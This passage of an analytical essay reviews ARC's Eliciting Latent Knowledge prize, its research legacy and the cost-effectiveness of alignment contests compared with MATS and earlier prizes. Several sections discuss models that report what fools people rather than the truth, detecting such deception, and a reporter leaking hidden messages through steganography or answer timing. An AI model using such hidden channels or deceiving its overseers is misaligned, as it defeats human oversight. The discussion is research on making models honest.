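That is about one career change for every eight people who enter because of an invitation. These numbers are also invented, and a real study would again need many more people to be confident in the result. ARC announced its contest to everyone at once, so nobody can run this comparison for 2022.

Entrants shared their proposals with ARC by email, so ARC could still survey all of them, including those who didn't win a prize. It could ask what they did before January 2022, what they did next and whether they had already been planning it.

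## What the contest added to research

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the results, it wrote that the number and quality of submissions had surprised it, and that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected.

ARC didn't say which ideas were new. The prize money is only a rough guide to this, because ARC may have paid more than the $5,000 minimum for some promising ideas it already knew.

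Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, which required a new idea but not a solution. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022) was open for the second half of January. Its 25 forecasters put the chance at 31 per cent, which suggests the outcome was not very surprising.

A LessWrong moderator who later featured some of ARC's work on ELK guessed that people had spent hundreds of hours, and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, encouraging solutions. The moderator didn't know of any proposal that people had considered both new and extremely promising. This is only one reader's impression, but it is consistent with ARC's decision to keep the $50,000.

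### Why so many proposals looked alike

If people who start from different places keep arriving at the same few ideas, those ideas may be most of what there is to find. That convergence would suggest that ARC had already mapped the problem well.

ARC didn't believe this when the contest began. It thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies, and the ELK report had said that even some of the simplest approaches needed more work. If that fraction had been a tenth, and entrants had picked strategies evenly from the whole range, about 20 of the 197 proposals would have matched something ARC had considered. In fact, most of the proposals did. Either ARC had explored many more of the possible strategies than it realised, or something steered entrants towards the ones it had explored.

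The ELK report could easily have steered the entrants. It taught them to look for regularizers, and the Alignment Research Center traced several kinds of proposal back to the report's suggestions. The report had discussed penalizing a reporter for depending on later parts of the predictor's computation, and several entrants proposed other ways to exploit differences in which parts reporters depend on. It had also suggested penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors, and two proposals made that penalty stricter. Many other proposals used AI assistants to help people label the data, an approach that also appeared in the report.

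Entrants also read each other's ideas. Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published restatements of proposals by David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, with one or two counterexamples to each. Dalrymple asked ARC to give part of his award to Scott Viteri for an earlier comment. ARC's rule about addressing every posted counterexample further encouraged this exchange, because late entrants were all trying to get past the same obstacles.

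ARC's private notes could help separate these explanations. An entrant who reached an idea that ARC had tried but never published can't have copied it from ARC, but she might have reached it by taking the obvious next step from the same worked examples. A better test would compare entrants with people who had heard the problem described without the report's list of strategies. Without such a comparison, the report seems the most likely main cause, because all the entrants had it and ARC could point to the passages they had extended.

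The cause of the convergence affects what the lack of a solution shows. A contest that produces no solution is some evidence that the problem has no easy answer. A later prize for two mathematical problems also brought in useful submissions but no complete solution. In *Matrix completion prize results*, the Alignment Research Center mainly concluded from this that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution.

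Let p be the chance, before the contest, that ELK has an easy solution which ARC has missed. If it has one, let q be the chance that a single independent attempt finds it. After n attempts have failed, the chance that an easy solution exists is

p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p].

Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that a solution existed, and that each independent attempt had a 2 per cent chance of finding it if it did (both figures are invented). If the 197 proposals were independent attempts and all failed, the chance that a solution exists falls to 0.8 per cent. If they were so similar that they amounted to 10 independent attempts, it falls only to 26 per cent. The more the report and the comments steered entrants toward similar ideas, the less we can infer from the failures about ideas that nobody tried.

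### One chance in three

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the results, a reader asked whether ARC now thought ELK was probably unsolvable, thought it was making rapid progress, or expected to have to relax the problem. Mark Xu answered that he saw rapid progress. He said that ARC had spent about nine months on ELK and had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" that would solve it, but had not found anything like a core obstruction and still had several approaches to try. He thought ARC was on track to meet the ELK report's goal of making significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

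Xu still wanted to solve the whole problem in the worst case and gave this a "maybe 1/3rd chance", without saying whether he meant the chance that a solution exists or the chance that ARC would find one. Christiano had earlier put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. If Xu meant the chance that ARC would find one, the two estimates are compatible, and the contest may not have changed anyone's mind. Together they would imply a two-thirds chance that ARC would find a solution if one exists.

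The critic who thought ARC was excluding the most promising directions started from the fact that training data don't determine a model's behaviour everywhere. Suppose a reporter has to answer one yes-or-no question in 40 possible situations, and people can label 30 of them. The other ten answers are open, so

2¹⁰ = 1,024

different reporters fit every label, and only one of them is right in all 40 situations. Something besides the labels has to favour that one. This is the structure that the critic thought no method could rely on if it had to work for all models.

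An entrant had made a similar argument in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. Someone also asked there whether ARC considered ELK solved if the honest system didn't have to be competitive with a dishonest one. This was a good question because the answer might have shown which of ARC's conditions made the problem so hard.

ARC doesn't appear to have answered the critic directly, but Xu had already explained, in the comment the critic was replying to, why ARC wouldn't relax the problem yet. ARC was working from a set of core intuitions about why ELK ought to be solvable, and would probably continue until it found those intuitions to be wrong or had gone a long time without tangible progress. An ARC researcher gave another reason in the discussion of the ELK report. Even if the worst-case problem proved impossible, the work should help with ELK in practice, mostly by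 suggesting possible algorithms and difficulties. Without the worst-case standard, this researcher would have turned to much messier reasoning based more on experiments.

The objection is right about the labels but overstates ARC's standard, which didn't require a strategy to work for every model someone could write down. The breaker had to describe a plausible predictor, and the builder could use anything that all plausible predictors share, such as being the product of training. The critic may still be right that plausible predictors have too little in common, and Xu offered intuitions on this point rather than an argument.

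### ARC's own research after the prize

By the middle of 2022, a few months after the contest, the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had turned to formal heuristic arguments. That year it published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about an open problem that ARC described as central to its approach to ELK. Presuming independence means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC wanted a precise account of when estimates made this way are reasonable and how to revise them.

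The contest may have pushed ARC in this direction, because a researcher might well stop looking for another regularizer if nearly every one fails for the same reason. But Xu was still optimistic about several approaches in March, and ARC hasn't said that the entries changed its plans.

Accounts of ARC's later work differ on how much of ELK remains in it. ARC's 2025 job notice still referred readers to the ELK report for its high-level agenda, which it summarised as designing training objectives that encourage systems to report their beliefs honestly. The notice presented heuristic reasoning as ARC's approach to that goal. A physicist who visited ARC late that year thought it had since shifted its agenda to something called the matching sampling principle (*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*).

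The fullest recent account is the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, probably from 2026. Its author, evidently Mike Winer, stresses that he doesn't speak for all of ARC. He describes a plan to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, then train it until the estimate is acceptably small. According to the matching sampling principle, researchers should be able to estimate this from the model's weights at least as well as they could by running the model on random inputs.

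Winer explains the difference with a problem about whole numbers. Give each number up to 2³⁰ a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and try to estimate the average score. Suppose that someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1 (invented figures), so that the scores add up to 40. A person relying on the sample would estimate

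40/1,000 = 0.04.

This assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The alternative is to presume that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so that each check affects only one number's contribution. The estimate is then

40/2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

The estimate could be badly wrong if the scores have a hidden pattern. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails, someone can point out the pattern and use it to correct the estimate.

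In the physicist's example, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of catastrophe is then below 10⁻³⁰, and nobody could test a model on enough sampled inputs to establish that.

In a comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone writing on ARC's behalf said it had given up an earlier, more limited view of what such methods should explain and now wanted to account for everything in a purely computational system. For instance, researchers should be able to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a model's chance of winning at chess, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games.

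This work differs greatly from the contest, in which most entrants tried to train a reporter that would stay honest in unfamiliar cases. ARC's researchers now try never to assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour they have seen. The human simulator is a good example of why they might want such a rule, but the ELK report described it before anyone entered the contest.

One counterexample from the results clearly reappears in ARC's later work. ARC had used indistinguishability obfuscation to defeat proposals for detecting a human simulator from its activations. In the recent account, ARC treats the same possibility as a threat to its own plan. If someone could scramble a model's weights this way, analyzing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms.

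This also partly answers the critic. ARC is still concerned with the worst case, but it would give the analyst the history of how the model came to be as well as the finished model. Winer describes the strategy as an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. The contest deserves at most some of the credit, because cryptographers had developed obfuscation long before it and ARC chose the counterexample itself. But ARC needed a counterexample because entrants had proposed detectors.

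Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the new agenda closest to the SmartVault, has made little progress. It would flag cases in which a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as footage of a diamond that comes from a hacked camera. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that it has mostly been set aside. He also considers distinguishing between making the world good and making the user think it is good a real technical problem. This is very nearly the problem ARC gave its entrants, and he places it in the most neglected part of the agenda.

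### Experiments elsewhere

Other researchers looked for latent knowledge in real language models. In an early attempt from 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues gave a model a statement and its negation and trained a small probe to read a probability of truth from the activations for each. If these probabilities are p₊ and p₋, the probe minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that assigns one half to both. People don't have to label anything as true or false. According to Longterm Wiki, the method did 4 per cent better than asking the model directly, averaged across ten datasets.

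Anyone who had worked through ARC's counterexamples could see a possible weakness. Suppose a thief has hacked the camera. A probe that tracks the truth might give "the diamond is safe" a probability of 0.1 and the negation 0.9. A probe that tracks what people believe might give 0.9 and 0.1. Both have a loss of

(0.9 + 0.1 − 1)² + 0.1² = 0.01,

so the formula can't tell them apart.

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested a related idea by checking whether a probe could recover the right answer from "quirky" models, which they had trained to give systematically wrong answers in certain contexts. Longterm Wiki reports that their best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts. An anomaly detector scored 0.95, meaning that it would rank a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one 95 per cent of the time.

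These early results were useful, but the models were far weaker than those of 2026, and the researchers knew the right answers. They had deliberately made the quirky models dishonest, so they could check whether the probe had found the dishonesty. ELK is about cases where nobody can check, and a high score on these tests does not establish that a probe would work in those cases.

Both teams used the language of latent knowledge, which the ELK report had made popular, but their papers were not necessarily products of the prize. The report came before the contest, and a researcher could take up its question without reading any of the entries. People often treated the report and the contest as one thing. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular explanation from July 2022, called ELK "a technical report / contest / paradigm".

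A reviewer who counted ARC's report among the most important LessWrong posts of 2021 praised its explanation of the problem and its method for testing solutions, and said it had led to a great deal of further work. The reviewer also noted that the problem was older than the report, and credited ARC with presenting it very well. By drawing more attention to the report, the prize may have influenced research that didn't use any of the entries.

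A paper could be credited to the contest more directly if it acknowledged an entry or used an idea that first appeared in one. In its 2025 job notice, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists five pieces of its research, including *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and papers on backdoors and on estimating the probability of rare outputs. It connects them with the ELK report but doesn't mention the contest. Winer likewise traces the matching sampling principle to older ideas about heuristic estimation. However, an entrant working elsewhere could have developed a proposal into a paper that ARC had no reason to list.

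### A map of failed approaches

The results post was arguably a contribution to research itself. Researchers often abandon an idea without writing down why, and the next person spends a week rediscovering the flaw. ARC published the main ideas alongside the reasons it thought they failed. Someone who thinks of rewarding a reporter for helping another AI can now learn in a few minutes that ARC thought steganography would defeat the idea.

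ARC might have written much of this without a contest, since it already knew most of the approaches and had published counterexamples to outsiders' ideas before. But it learned from the entries which ideas people were likely to have, and it found some fixes and counterexamples that it hadn't considered. ARC also had to decide whether each idea failed for a known reason or required a new counterexample. In doing so, it identified the counterexamples it was least sure of, such as the one against compressing the predictor's state, where a proof in either direction would be especially useful.

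ARC's counterexamples show only that a method can fail under certain assumptions, some of which ARC admitted were pessimistic. An engineer who only needs a method to work on ordinary networks shouldn't rule out a whole family of methods because of these counterexamples.

Some readers began using the Alignment Research Center's grouping of proposals almost at once. In a comment on the results, one reader took up the family that trains a sequence of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. The commenter suggested giving each predictor a translator trained to answer in terms of the next weaker predictor's activations. Only the weakest predictor would then need a reporter that answers people.

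A translator could still simulate the weaker predictor instead of translating. But that predictor would be only slightly simpler than the one above it, so this should save much less computation than simulating a human does. The commenter then played the breaker and suggested that at some point a little extra complexity might suddenly make simulation take less computation than translation. P.'s proposal to use Bayes' rule might help with that. Errors could also accumulate. If each of 100 translators independently preserved the truth 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain would do so only about 37 per cent of the time.

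The entrant who posted as throwaway8238 used the map differently, to test a theory. They argued that most of ARC's families fail because the proposals don't control some secret channel of information. Even a reporter that could answer only one question with "yes" or "no" might send a message through the time it takes to respond. The entrant claimed that this channel has no finite limit, which is too strong for any real clock. If the owner can distinguish 1,000 possible delays, the delay carries at most

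log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

An engineer could keep the reporter from sending information through the timing of its answers by releasing every answer after the same delay, but the reporter could still use its choice of "yes" or "no" as a code.

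## How other contests and training programmes compare

Paul Christiano had earlier helped to run the AI Alignment Prize, which began in November 2017 and paid for publicly posted technical, philosophical or strategic ideas. After the first round, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, called it a success. They had received over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped, and tripled the planned $5,000 in awards. Christiano funded three more rounds, which Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran. The last drew only 10 entries, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) ended the prize in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*.

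| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The AI Alignment Prize paid $60,000 in total. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but the four amounts it lists add up to $60,000, as do the individual awards in the organisers' announcements.

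The table probably exaggerates the fall in interest. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted 12 participants rather than 12 entries when they announced the third round's results, and until then one person could submit several pieces on different topics. They still noticed a drop, and set the fourth round's deadline at the end of the year in case two and a half months had been too short.

### Why people stopped entering

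One of the organisers, evidently Slepnev, thought the first rounds had attracted people because the prize was new. He didn't believe anyone would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and he expected that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. Prestige was a stronger incentive, but the prize had little of it. He suggested ending the prize, mainly because he didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing.

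A commenter had expected the number of entrants to level off, since each has a better chance when fewer people enter. Awards went to about 15 per cent of entries in the first round and 40 per cent in the last, but the better odds didn't bring people back. Slepnev answered that a prize loses prestige as it loses entrants. Money may not be able to replace that prestige. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looked into alignment prizes in 2022, reported only a weak correlation between large cash prizes and prestige, though its researcher had spent about 16 hours on the subject and called the work very preliminary.

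Participants had a different explanation. One guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and then become discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. Another had stopped paying attention because the winners were mostly people who would have done the work anyway.

The announcements largely support this complaint. Ten people won money in the first two rounds, and seven of them were affiliated with organisations such as DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The three unaffiliated winners received $5,000 of the $30,000 in prize money.

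At least one winner had not been able to give alignment his full attention. When a commenter claimed that every winner had, a student who had won in the third round, evidently Alexander Turner, disagreed. He had been doing coursework and research on designing molecules, and had worked on his winning idea in his spare time, probably for 5 to 10 hours a week. He won again in the fourth round. But he had also used the idea in an application to an AI safety research centre, so he was already trying to enter the field.

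The first round had encouraged at least one other outsider, who wrote that the prize had spurred them to put some effort into alignment. They were confident that the money wasn't the reason, and thought the prize had shown them that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs.

The prize also changed what established researchers did. Scott Garrabrant had left his winning essay about 20 per cent written for months, and said he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Another winner, evidently Vanessa Kosoy, would probably have written the essay on her research agenda much later or not at all, because she rarely published anything without a substantial theorem.

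The organisers hadn't required any such effect. In a comment on the second-round results (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), a reader questioned the point of giving first prize to a 67-page paper that was already in progress. The reply, evidently from Christiano, was that he wanted good alignment work to be consistently funded, whether or not a prize had caused it. If organisers paid only for extra work, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had made a difference. That is a reasonable defence of a prize for good research, but such a prize will give much of its money to people who don't need recruiting.

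Slepnev seems to have agreed by the end. After reading the comments on the fourth round, he wrote that the money would be better spent on getting more people started. He thought beginners needed gradual rewards, so the effort probably shouldn't be a competition at all. ARC's $5,000 minimum and $1,000 honorable mentions were closer to what he had in mind, although ARC didn't say it had learned from the earlier prize.

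Little is known about how the earlier prize affected its winners' careers. Two of them, John Maxwell and Abram Demski, later won ELK prizes too, so some of the same people entered both contests. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the earlier prize but doesn't appear to have done so.

### A prize for a future colleague

The research organisation ALTER later offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the mathematics of Kosoy's agenda by October 2023. The organiser, evidently Kosoy, described hiring people to continue the work as "my foremost reason for organizing this prize". ALTER would consider interested winners for a research job, but didn't guarantee one.

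ALTER's prize was much harder to win than ARC's minimum award. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and each judge would score them from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 16. ALTER would pay nothing unless a finalist scored at least 12. It promised contestants no guidance because it wanted to identify people who could work with very little of it, but Kosoy expected to comment on well-written proposals and answer technical questions.

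This design tests for independence, which matters if the organisation can't spare anyone to train a new colleague, but it also puts people off. One commenter on ALTER's announcement wrote that they were sadly "far from good enough" to contribute. Another welcomed having more than a year to enter, because other contests had closed before they could. ALTER said it would announce the winner publicly but doesn't appear to have named one, so perhaps nobody reached 12 points.

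A 2022 student contest run from the University of California, Berkeley, asked for much less originality than the Eliciting Latent Knowledge Prize. Entrants had to explain an existing piece of research clearly, a task alignment researchers call distillation. Students at 26 universities sent in 48 entries, 17 of which won money. Most prizes were $250 or $500.

The distillation contest reached some new people. Five entries came from Berkeley, mostly from students who had never dealt with the local effective altruism group that organised the contest, and one of these newcomers won $500. Someone also judged the overall winner to be at about the right level for MATS, the mentoring programme where Jacob Hilton has taught. These are early signs of interest and ability, and the organiser published them too soon to know how anyone's career turned out.

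Explaining a paper is good practice for reading and writing, but it doesn't show whether someone can produce a new idea or notice when one fails. ARC needed colleagues who could do both, so a distillation contest would have been a better way for it to find people worth teaching than people to hire.

### Twelve weeks with a mentor

Rethink Priorities worried that a prize might get only ten hours of optional attention from each person, while a salary gets something close to full-time work. MATS is closer to a salaried job, since its fellows spend 12 weeks on research with a mentor. That is 480 hours at 40 hours a week, compared with Xu's figure of 30 hours for a newcomer trying ELK. According to MATS, more than 80 per cent of fellows who apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months get one.

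MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made offers to 126 people, or 5.7 per cent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis hosted outside the programme's own website. An AI screen and then AI-graded scores cut the pool to 804, and mentors ranked 189 of those. The theory track, which is the closest to ARC's work, made offers to 36 of its 687 applicants.

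MATS chooses people before they do the research, while ARC chose them afterwards. Even the ELK entrants who won nothing had at least tried the problem, but most of the people MATS turned away had only filled in forms and had their materials scored.

For the summer of 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The full cost per fellow is more than $27,000 because MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel, offices and staff. An extension at the winter 2027 rate would add $46,000 to $92,000 in stipends alone.

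MATS has 631 alumni, and 75 per cent of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. The programme's website, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gives the same figure for alumni in general, without the cutoff. An older MATS notice gave a figure of 80 per cent for those who graduated before 2025. The share may have fallen because some alumni left the field or because the newest graduates had more trouble finding work.

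An earlier survey shows how much such figures can depend on who answers. In 2024, utilistrutil (2024), in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, reported that 78 per cent of 72 respondents were doing alignment work, but only 46 per cent of alumni had replied. About 56 people out of 157 had therefore said they worked on alignment. If none of the others did, the true share was

56/157 ≈ 36 per cent,

and if all of the others did, it was

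(56 + 85)/157 ≈ 90 per cent.

The truth was probably well inside this range. According to a later analysis of a 2025 survey by MATS, the 123 respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and their opinions about what the programme had done for them were not a controlled estimate of its effect.

ARC has no equivalent figure for its awardees, and the two wouldn't be comparable anyway, because almost everyone who applies to MATS already wants to work in the field, while an ELK entrant might only have liked the puzzle. Some MATS fellows, like some of ARC's awardees, would have entered the field anyway, so fewer than 75 per cent work in it because of the programme.

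### What a career change might have cost

ARC's $274,000 came to about $1,390 per proposal, compared with about $606 per entry for the AI Alignment Prize. MATS spends at least 19 times as much per fellow as ARC spent per proposal, but it gives each fellow far more training.

For recruitment, cost per changed career is a more useful measure than cost per proposal. Nobody knows how many awardees changed careers because of the ELK prize, so the rows below are scenarios, not estimates. The last column gives the share of MATS fellows who would have to change careers for MATS, at $27,000 a fellow, to match the prize's cost per changed career.

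| Awardees who changed course because of the prize | Prize money per changed career | Share of MATS fellows needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $137,000 | 20 per cent |
| 5 | $54,800 | 49 per cent |
| 10 | $27,400 | 99 per cent |

If the contest changed two careers, it looks expensive, and MATS could easily have done better. If it changed ten, MATS could hardly match it even if nearly all its fellows owed their careers to the programme. Every figure in the last column is too low because a fellow costs more than $27,000.

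The prize money also leaves out ARC's staff time. The distillation contest took its organisers and judges about 130 to 150 hours, including advertising, or roughly three hours per entry. If ARC spent as long on each entry, its time would have been worth $45,000 to $120,000, which would raise the cost per career in the middle scenario from $54,800 to about $64,000 to $79,000.

However, the scenarios include only awardees. If the contest also changed the plans of people who won nothing, the cost per career was lower than in these scenarios.

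### Which parts of the design mattered

The ELK prize drew almost twice as many proposals in six weeks as the AI Alignment Prize drew entries in four rounds. Some of the difference must come from money, since ARC paid more than four times as much. More people had probably also heard of alignment by 2022.

But the self-contained problem very likely helped. Entrants in the AI Alignment Prize first had to find a question worth answering, and some didn't realise that a blog post would count. ARC gave everyone the same question and a long list of worked examples. The distillation contest also told people exactly what to produce, and it attracted 48 entries with small prizes. According to Rethink Priorities, people were more likely to take part in some earlier AI safety contests when the topic belonged to mainstream research. ELK was outside mainstream research, so newcomers depended on ARC's report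 for nearly all the background.

The low bar also helped ARC attract entrants. People lost interest in the AI Alignment Prize when they compared themselves with its winners, and at least one reader gave up on ALTER's prize before starting. ARC told entrants they could win with an idea it already knew. This probably mattered more than the odds of winning, since better odds didn't keep the AI Alignment Prize going. However, ARC ran its contest only once. The AI Alignment Prize also looked successful after its first round, and a second ELK prize might have lost entrants in the same way.

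There is less reason to think that feedback attracted participants. Mowshowitz and Slepnev emailed comments to many first-round participants and offered to help with early entries in later rounds, but participation still fell. Feedback could still have taught recipients a great deal, as it did in P.'s long exchange with Christiano. Clear rules for winning might have taught more people with less effort. Rethink Priorities credited Xu with the point that entrants should know what a winning proposal requires, rather than depend on a few researchers' opinions of whether it will work. ARC's published counterexamples gave entrants some of that guidance.

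An organiser's ability to hire entrants mattered mainly after the judging. The AI Alignment Prize could identify someone like Turner but had no job attached, whereas ARC could invite a promising entrant to apply. ALTER advertised the possibility of a job much more openly than ARC did, but its contest could lead to one only if an entrant first met the standard for the prize.
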